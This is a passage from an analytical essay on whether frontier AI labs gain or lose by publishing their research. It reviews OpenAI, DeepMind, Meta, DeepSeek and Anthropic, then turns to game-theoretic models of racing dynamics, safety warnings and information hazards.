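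Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less sure than Sutskever that closing was right. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote in a question session on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the top priority. That spring, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* discussed whether the shift away from openness had been unnecessary, or even bad for the business. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its best models closed.

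By 2026 OpenAI was guarding its research closely. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that, according to the company, the three had broken its rules for handling sensitive information. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solution might break encryption. That instruction restricts what they may study, whether or not they would have published it.

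### Google DeepMind

Google tightened its publication rules in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared and a month before the GPT-4 report. Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. At a meeting that month, he told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after turning the work into products. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* carries the Washington Post's account of the meeting, which came from two people who knew what Dean had said.

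After its merger that April, Google DeepMind restricted publishing further. In April 2025 the Financial Times described its rules, drawing on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers needed several approvals to publish, and papers that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

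DeepMind's publication rules protected Google's reputation as well as its methods. DeepMind was reluctant to publish comparisons that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers about security weaknesses in other companies' systems because publishing them might have seemed hostile. A paper showing that Gemini does badly on some test gives a rival almost nothing to copy, so blocking it doesn't protect Google's lead and may deprive the lab of useful criticism.

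DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but replied that it still shared a great deal of research and had to balance this against its competitive interests. Google also kept giving away Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models, which had passed 900 million downloads by August 2026, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, said in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the restrictions would slow the whole field. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another AlphaFold so readily. She may well be right, but her argument is about what others lose and is little evidence of how the restrictions affect DeepMind's own speed.

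Google's results since then have gone up and down. In late 2025 Gemini 3 outperformed every rival and prompted OpenAI to declare a "code red", as Google had done after ChatGPT. Google soon lost this lead, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). By August 2026 Google had repeatedly missed its own release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and its best model on sale ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

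Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. Staff also described burnout. Nobody in Nolan's account blames the publishing rules.

Some scientists told the Financial Times that they left directly because of the rules, and one called a ban on publishing "a career killer". Their departures must have hurt DeepMind somewhat. But judging by its hiring figures, many of those who left went to labs that publish no more about their best models than Google does.

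That August Google moved Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, from chief executive to chair and gave daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu in California. Google had already overhauled its research strategy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. By late October it had released Gemini 4, and Artificial Analysis had published a post titled *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Within about a year Google had fallen from first place to well behind and then regained the lead. Nobody has reported any large change in its publishing rules over that time, so the rules can't be the reason for both the fall and the recovery.

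### Meta

Meta was the most open of the large American labs from 2023 to 2025, when it released the weights of its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended this approach in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. According to Epoch AI, his reasons included privacy, the safety that comes from many people examining a model, and the improvements that outside developers would make.

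The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. Critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests, according to *Life After Llama*. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that as AI became more powerful, Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

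Meta's reorganised lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without the weights. The Decoder noted that Meta had never done this, and that independent tests showed the model closing the gap to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Meta recovered around the time it stopped releasing weights, but withholding them can't have made Muse Spark any better, because a lab decides whether to release weights after it has trained the model. A much more likely cause is the billions of dollars that Meta had spent on staff and equipment, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

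Meta changed course again within four months. In an August essay, Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needed open models to compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Fortune (2026), he also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model Meta had released.

He did not extend the promise to its successors. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would release the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, but the exemption does not cover frontier models. Opening its best models would therefore save Meta little regulatory trouble in Europe.

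Meta released the promised weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Three days earlier, Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Meta evidently kept that model's weights closed, since AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open as the second open-weight model in the Muse family, after the much smaller Muse Glimmer.

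In late 2026, Meta keeps its newest model to itself and gives away one it has already surpassed, much as Google and Alibaba do. Seven weeks is too short to see how the latest change has affected Meta, and developers who built on Llama have to guess how long that change will last.

### DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba

DeepSeek has published its methods and weights all along, so its progress can't be compared before and after a change. It is still the best example of a lab that advanced quickly while publishing openly. Its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computation to train, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

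Openness may have helped DeepSeek to recruit. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are paid about twice as much as DeepSeek's, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. DeepSeek might be able to hire excellent people for half the pay because of the discount that Stern found among biologists. It might also just be hiring in a market where pay is lower, since other Chinese labs presumably pay less than American ones too.

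Chinese labs may also owe part of their rise to closed American models. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of a strong model's output can be enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It guesses, on patchy evidence, that such copying can cut the computing power a lab needs several times over. If so, an open lab could rise quickly largely because of what it took from closed ones.

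DeepSeek's success persuaded some competitors to be more open. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 and named DeepSeek as a reason. By contrast, Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases.

Both companies' moves make sense as responses to their circumstances. Baidu needed attention and had little that rivals wanted to copy, so it gave up almost nothing by opening. Alibaba had strong models and could sell access to them through its large cloud business. Because each company's position shaped its policy, their decisions are poor evidence of how publishing affects a lab.

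### Anthropic

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has never released the weights of its Claude models or a full account of how it trains them. In March 2023, it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This differs from the reason Sutskever gave for GPT-4, but not publishing protects Anthropic from competitors just as well.

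Anthropic does publish a lot of other research, including papers on the safety of its models, how they misbehave and what happens inside them. It has also described a few training techniques, notably constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In 2024 it released a free standard for connecting models to other software, which OpenAI and Google then adopted. Anthropic wants as many tools as possible to work with Claude, so it benefits when competitors use the standard, even though they benefit too.

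By August 2026 Anthropic was one of the two American labs that Nolan's sources saw as furthest ahead. It is the best example of a lab that has done well while keeping most of its methods secret, though other advantages could account for much of its success. Its founders brought know-how from OpenAI, it had far more computing power than the open Chinese labs, and it concentrated early on coding, which DeepMind's engineers thought Google had neglected.

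### The labs side by side

| Lab | What it published, and when this changed | What followed | Main confounding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most research at first; withheld GPT-4's method in March 2023 | Led for a year, and remains among the leaders | Computing power, and a lead it had built before the change |
| Google DeepMind | Freely until February 2023; reported six-month embargo in April 2025 | Led in late 2025, fell behind by August 2026, recovered by late October | Product focus, especially the neglect of coding |
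| Meta | Llama weights from 2023; closed Muse Spark in April 2026; older weights again from autumn 2026 | Narrowed the gap with its first closed model; too early to judge the return to open weights | Reorganisation and very expensive hiring |
| DeepSeek | Weights and methods throughout | Rose from obscurity to near the frontier | Possible training on rivals' models |
| Alibaba | Most Qwen weights; signs of closing by April 2026 | Too early to judge | A cloud business that sells access to its models |
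| Anthropic | Much safety research, few training methods | Rose from a start-up in 2021 to the front | Computing power, focus on coding, experienced founders |

A lab's publishing policy evidently doesn't decide whether it wins. OpenAI led after closing, Google both led and fell behind after closing, DeepSeek rose quickly while open, and Meta lost ground while open. But publishing could still have a real effect. In the worked example of a lab 12 months ahead of its rival, publishing shortened the lead by 1.2 months in a year. Nobody could pick out a gain or loss of about one month a year from the records of six labs, because other changes in their positions are much larger. RAND estimates that a leading lab's effective computing power grows about 15-fold a year, and at that rate having ten times a rival's computing power is worth about ten months. Google fell behind at least five companies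 in well under a year.

Labs also tend to change their publishing policy after a shock, which makes the results misleading. Google tightened its rules after ChatGPT, and Meta closed its models after the failure of Llama 4. A lab that has just had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whatever it decides about publishing, so any new policy it adopts then is likely to look successful.

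Labs that restrict publishing usually move people and chips into products at the same time. At DeepMind, according to ITdaily, teams working on Gemini got more resources than research teams. If Gemini improved faster afterwards, the extra resources may have helped more than the publishing restrictions.

### Why the record may flatter secrecy

Supporters of openness can argue that the closed labs are still benefiting from an earlier, more open period. OpenAI built its language models on Google's transformer, promised its first recruits that they could publish, and got a valuable correction to its scaling laws from DeepMind. A lab that closes keeps the staff and ideas it already has, and its rivals immediately stop learning from it. The losses come later, as good people go elsewhere and mistakes survive because no outsider can see them. Corporate papers in Shvadron's study took eight years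 or more to lead to company patents based on outside work. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report less than four years ago, so any losses may not be visible yet.

A closed lab also still reads what open labs publish. DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and for training by trial and error are as useful to a closed lab like Anthropic as to an open one like Alibaba. Closed labs may therefore owe some of their success to other labs staying open, and they might do much worse if every lab were as secretive.

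It is plausible that publishing less harms a lab only after a delay, and the record so far could hardly refute this. Google's troubles in the fourth year of its stricter publication rules might be an early sign of that harm, although the engineers gave other reasons. Anthropic is harder to explain this way, because it has kept most of its training methods private since 2021 and shows no sign of slowing down. Each further year without a slowdown makes it less likely that the harm is only delayed.

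### Why the record may flatter openness

Supporters of secrecy can reply that open labs rose quickly because they started from behind. A follower can train on the outputs of the leader's models and pursue what the leader has shown to be possible. It also risks little by publishing, since the labs ahead of it probably know most of what it has found. DeepSeek's rise therefore suggests that a lab in its position can be open without much harm to itself, but it is weak evidence about a lab in the lead. Since GPT-4, no lab has taken the overall lead with a model whose weights and training method it had made public.

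Meta didn't lack money or chips, and it gave away its best models for more than two years, but it never led. Its openness may have hurt it somewhat, but Llama 4's main problem seems to have been the quality of the model, which giving away the weights did not cause.

The lack of open labs among the leaders is also weaker evidence than it seems that secrecy helps a lab get ahead. If labs stop publishing their methods once they have something worth protecting, every leader will be closed even if secrecy did not help it take the lead. OpenAI built its lead first and withheld its method afterwards.

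Google's experience is the best evidence that secrecy helps a leading lab. Before 2023, Google was widely thought to lead the world in AI research and published nearly everything, and its papers helped OpenAI overtake it. But Google was also slow to offer the public a chatbot. If it had launched one before OpenAI did, its openness might have looked like a strength.

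## Does openness make the race between labs faster or more dangerous?

Google's papers helped OpenAI overtake it and brought more companies into the competition at the frontier. A lab that fears losing its place may rush its work and test its models less. Researchers call this pressure racing dynamics, and it is why what labs publish matters even to people who don't care which lab wins.

Publishing research can speed up or slow down the lab that publishes it, and it can do either to the field as a whole. The table shows what each combination means for a lab that wants to win the race and for a public that wants labs to be careful.

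| | The field speeds up | The field slows down |
|---|---|---|
| The lab speeds up | Lab: gains ground only if it benefits more than its closest rival. Public: less time to prepare, and often a closer race. | Lab: the best outcome, because its lead grows. Public: the leader can afford to be careful, but one company may end up with great power. |
| The lab slows down | Lab: the worst outcome. Public: less time to prepare and, if the lab was leading, a closer race. | Lab: keeps its lead only if its rivals slow down at least as much. Public: more time to prepare. |

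In the worked example of a lab 12 months ahead of its rival, both labs sped up and the lead still shrank. After 1956, Bell's field may have sped up while Bell, the publisher, did not. It is harder to see how publishing could slow a field down. Firms might wait for each other's results, or a leader's announcement might persuade its rivals to give up. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) considers waiting a possible side effect of laws that make drug companies disclose their project results.

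*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each lab tries to maximise its lead over its best competitor. Suppose a lab has 10 points of progress, its closest rival has 9 and a third lab has 4. If the lab opens its AI model, it gains 1 point from outside help, while the rival gains 0.5 and the third lab gains 3. The lab should open, because its lead grows from 1 point to 1.5. The public may like this less, because the third lab is now 4 points behind the leader instead of 6. In the paper's model, labs that are far behind also have more reason to open than the leaders do.

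### Bostrom's argument about close races

Bostrom looked at openness from the public's point of view. His main concern was the arrival of superintelligent AI, which could be catastrophic if its makers did not know how to control it.

Bostrom first considered speed. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. He expected safety research to be fairly open in any case, so more openness would mostly speed up everything else. But faster progress would also bring the benefits sooner to people now alive, almost 1% of whom die each year, and a superintelligent AI might prevent other disasters, such as those from synthetic biology. He gave these points little weight because he doubted that somewhat more openness would change the speed of AI very much.

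He worried more that openness would make the race closer. If every lab has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more labs will be near the front. Suppose a lab needs six months to build and test the controls after the rest of its system works. A lab with a year's lead can take the six months, but a lab with a two-month lead would lose first place to a less careful one if it did. A close race also makes it hard to use any safety measure that weakens the system. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a lab with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

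A close race makes it less likely that one small group will capture the benefits of AI. Musk gave this as one of his reasons for founding OpenAI. But a close race also means that more parties must agree before the world can limit a dangerous technology. Openness may also improve safety research directly. Developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because they get constant feedback on what it can do. Outside critics should therefore help safety work more than capability work.

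Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately. He thought labs should share their safety techniques, as long as this did not give away too much else, and be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Being open about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about science and code worried him most, though mainly in the final stages of the race, since anything published long before then would have spread anyway. A lab could start open and close later, as OpenAI did. But if a lab can stop being open, its openness does not commit it to sharing the benefits of AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to want openness.

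Leads at the frontier usually last only weeks, much less than Bostrom's six months, even though the labs that held them mostly kept their methods secret. A lab with such a short lead has little of it to give up by publishing, so an ordinary paper probably reduces safety less than Bostrom's argument suggests. The argument still applies to a lab with a large advance that nobody else has found.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

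Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled part of this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When μ is large, capability matters much more than taking fewer precautions.

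Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will try to overtake unless *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader can't afford to be any safer than

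*s* = Δ/*e*

If two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, and *e* is 1, the leader's safety level depends on what the teams know. When each knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk that its AI causes a disaster is 90%. When each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/2, so the leader chooses 0.95 and the risk is 5%.

The next table gives the overall chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

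| Enmity *e* | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When the teams hate losing, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own. When they mind losing less and can gain a lot by cutting corners, knowing everyone's capability is the safer of the two, because a weak team that sees its rival is even weaker has less need to take risks.

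Publishing test scores shows rivals how large Δ is, while publishing methods makes Δ smaller. By the formula above, a leader who loses half its lead must give up half its precautions. A lab with a close rival therefore does more harm by publishing its methods than by publishing its scores, especially since rivals can learn much of what the scores reveal by testing a released model. Because of such testing, the case in which nobody knows anything isn't possible for companies that sell their models. The race model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, while real labs can change theirs when they see what a rival does.

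Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, applied a similar model to states racing to build a dangerous military technology. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that information can make a race safer or more dangerous, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut corners to win. In both versions, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

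### When an announcement makes a rival give up

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) examines when a firm would want its rival to know how well it is doing. In the model, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each decides from moment to moment how hard to work. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without showing how it was done, as SpaceX does when it launches a rocket in public.

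Announcing a breakthrough discourages a rival that has not yet made one, so it works less, but a rival that has made one learns that the race is level and works harder. Firms therefore announce at once when research is difficult, because the rival is probably still at the beginning, and keep quiet when it is easy, because the rival will soon catch up. Kocourek measures difficulty by the profit a firm without competitors could expect after paying for its research. Firms always announce if that profit is less than about 26% of the patent's value, never announce if it is more than about 35%, and sometimes announce in between. The firm that announces first puts itself at a disadvantage, because the other then has no reason ever to reveal its own progress.

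There is some evidence of deterrence in the drug industry, where trials take years. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) uses data on individual clinical trials and reports that some announcements of interim success deterred competitors from investing in the same treatment area.

Frontier AI looks more like Kocourek's easy case, because rivals catch up in weeks or months. Kocourek also assumes that both firms know from the start that the breakthroughs are possible, but in AI, rivals often learn this from an announcement. OpenAI's preview of o1, for example, spurred its rivals on instead of discouraging them. Announcing a breakthrough therefore probably won't scare off a close rival.

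Where deterrence works, it could make a race safer by giving the leader more time, though Kocourek's model doesn't include accidents. In his calculations, firms do better when they can choose whether to announce than when a rule forces them to.

*Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) gives another reason to be wary of such rules. In its model, firms compete to invest first in a risky project, and each has some evidence of its own about whether the project is worth doing. A firm that waited could learn more, but a rival might invest first. If the firms are alike and the first takes everything, competition eliminates all the profit, and the amount of evidence they disclose doesn't affect welfare.

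The result changes if some firms disclose more than others. Welfare is then highest when firms differ as much as possible in how much they disclose, so a policy that pushes all of them towards openness may reduce welfare, especially when competition is severe. If firms choose their own policies, a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best, because it leads them to choose differently from one another. The model covers when firms invest but not how carefully they build, so it applies only loosely to AI safety. Still, a mix of open and closed labs may be better than it looks, and a rule that treats every lab alike could remove that mix.

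### When a safety warning reveals progress

A lab that warns of a dangerous ability usually has a model with that ability, so rivals may read the warning as news of progress. Rivals could have drawn that conclusion in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has proof of such a danger and must decide whether to publish it, knowing that a rival may respond by speeding up.

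| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | The chance that a lab with a dangerous finding is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone its rival could still match | 0.6 |
| *u* | How likely the rival must think it that the lab is advanced before speeding up is worth the cost and risk | 0.4 |
| *K*_L, *K*_H | What a less advanced lab and an advanced lab lose if the rival speeds up | 1 and 2 |
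| *C* | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning (each lab's cost is a random number between 0 and *C*) | 5 |
| *b* | What a lab gains by warning, from a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward | 1.5, then 2 |
| *x* | How often the rival speeds up after a warning | To be found |

An advanced lab loses more when its rival speeds up because it has a valuable lead to protect. The proof of danger makes the rival more cautious by making rushing look riskier. Ding includes this effect in *u*.

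If *b* is 1.5 and the rival never speeds up after a warning, labs will warn if their cost is below 1.5, which is true of 30% of the advanced labs and 30% of the others. Advanced labs then send 60% of the warnings. The rival benefits from speeding up when that share is above 40%, so it should speed up. If the rival instead always speeds up after a warning, an advanced lab would gain 1.5 by warning and lose 2, so it would stay silent. Only less advanced labs would warn, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. Because the rival would want to change its behavior in both cases, in equilibrium it speeds up some of the time.

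Because of this, an advanced lab warns with probability (*b* − *K*_H*x*)/*C*, and a less advanced one with probability (*b* − *K*_L*x*)/*C*. The rival is content to speed up only sometimes if exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced labs. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *b*/*b*†, where *b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*)

With these values, *b*† is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. The table compares the two levels of reward.

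| | *b* = 1.5 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 54% | 71% |
| Advanced labs that warn when they find a danger | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Less advanced labs that warn when they find a danger | 19.3% | 25.7% |
| Rival's estimate of the chance that a warning lab is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Dangerous findings that lead the rival to speed up | 6.9% | 12.2% |

Advanced labs stay silent more often than other labs with the same proof of danger. Raising the reward by a third produces a third more warnings, but 78% more cases in which the rival speeds up. Checking only the warnings' accuracy and what kind of lab sent them would show no change. The estimate stays at exactly 40% because Ding gives the rival a single threshold. If speeding up costs some rivals more than others, the estimate rises a little with the reward.

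Whether warnings make the world safer depends on how much danger the rival adds by speeding up. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because others can prepare, and a rival speeding up raises it by 4. Applying these figures to the table above gives a net reduction in risk of about 0.9 points per warning at the smaller reward and 0.1 at the larger. Even counting the extra warnings, the total reduction is nearly four fifths smaller at the larger reward.

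In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident when labs get no outside reward for giving them. An accident would hurt the lab too, and a lower chance of one is all it gains from warning, so it would not warn if the rival's reaction made an accident more likely. With an outside reward, such as money or good publicity, a lab could gain from warning even when that raises the risk, although a small reward can still help if the lab would bear little of the harm.

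Ding has no data on how rivals respond, and notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But labs do react to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough by someone else. Bostrom's advice to be open about safety techniques seems sound, but in Ding's model a safety publication can start the race Bostrom wanted to avoid, though only if the rival thinks it can catch up. If the lab's lead is out of reach, news of progress discourages the rival instead.

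### What happens when people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited 338 people online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. That risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

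Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When the players were level and the player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe.

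The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe when they were further ahead.

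All the players could see each other's choices and progress, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. Hiding this information from half the pairs would directly test Armstrong and colleagues' claim. The players' behavior suggests that seeing how rival labs behave matters, as well as seeing their progress. If a lab could show its rivals that it was taking precautions, they might take some too.

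*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though the expected value of building AGI is negative for them. This can be rational if others would go ahead anyway, because a firm that stayed out would give up the prize and still face much of the danger.

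The model does not include publishing, but publishing makes it easier for new firms to enter. If the newcomers took researchers and chips from existing labs, publishing would have the effect that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. If they brought new money and chips, the effect would be less clear. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market.

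### How close, how decisive and how widely shared

The models disagree mostly because they assume different gaps between competitors. A rival may slow down if it learns it has no chance, but will hurry if it learns it is almost level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough that news from one should make the others hurry. A lab with a tenth of their computing power might in theory give up, but many such labs make their money by following a few months behind, so an announcement would just help them choose what to copy next.

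The race is also less dangerous when losing it is less bad. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity (how bad a team considers a rival's win) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23% when μ is 2 and everyone knows everyone's capability. Several AI companies now earn large sums at once, so a company can come second in the chatbot market and still do well. The race would become much more dangerous if the labs came to believe that the first superintelligent AI would determine everything that followed. Bostrom suggested that companies could prepare for this by holding each other's shares, setting up joint ventures or promising to collaborate, so that each would gain from a rival's success.

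Labs' incentive to share safety research also depends on who an accident would hurt. If it would hurt every lab, each has a selfish reason to share safety techniques with its rivals and warn them of dangers. If it would hurt only the careless lab, as in the experiment, a rival might even benefit. Most of the harm from a serious AI accident would probably fall on people outside the industry, so labs would have some reason to share and to warn, but less than the public would want.

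All the arguments for protecting a leader's head start assume that the leader would use it to be careful. Google's slowness to release a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared somewhat supports this, but Google may have been protecting its search business as much as its users. A lab gives up almost no time for caution by publishing a method its rivals would find within a month. It gives up much more if the method would have kept it a year ahead, because that is one of the few leads long enough for a lab to stop for six months and still be in front.

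## Which results should a lab publish, delay or withhold?

A published result can do harm without changing which lab is ahead. It may teach a criminal to fake someone's voice, or help a careless developer build a system that nobody can control. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. A lab that takes such hazards seriously has to judge its results case by case, and its commercial interests will sometimes favour the wrong choice.

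### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. The idea alone may be enough to guide a well-prepared reader. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, so a list of the most promising ones saves them a long search.

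AI labs can create data hazards, attention hazards and idea hazards. The weights of a model that writes malicious software are a data hazard, because anyone who downloads them can use them. A safety report that ranks the worst things people can do with a released model may be an attention hazard. OpenAI's preview of o1 shows that an idea can spread without the details, since rivals had similar models within months.

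Holding back the details therefore protects mainly against data hazards. A lab worried about an idea would have to withhold the result itself, and even that can fail, because obvious secrecy suggests that the hidden information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Flyorov similarly inferred that fission research was valuable when American papers on it stopped appearing. A lab would attract less notice if it reviewed every paper and regularly delayed some, so that no single gap in its output stood out.

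### Whether a paper helps attackers or defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed asking whether a publication would give more help to people who want to misuse the research or to people trying to stop them. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people would work on a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

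Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a new technique. Five are skilled enough to invent it themselves, and 60 could not use it even with the full paper. The paper enables the other 35 to use it, and Shevlane and Dafoe would place these groups in the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. If the lab also releases working code, perhaps 50 of the 60 can use the technique too, which brings the number of groups the release enables to 85. Code matters most to less skilled attackers, and a model's weights matter most to those who can't afford to train one.

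Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers set this argument aside and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That is good advice for a conference or a professional body, but a poor guide to what one lab achieves by withholding a result. If a competitor publishes the same result a month later, the lab has prevented at most a month of misuse.

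Much of the argument for openness comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its makers in private, gives them time to repair it and then publishes. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes a broad consensus among security researchers that systems are usually safer when outsiders can examine them. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy.

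Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders because programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet, and because attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that publishing AI research has these advantages. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove.

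Automatic detection may not help much either. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, but they don't measure how often.

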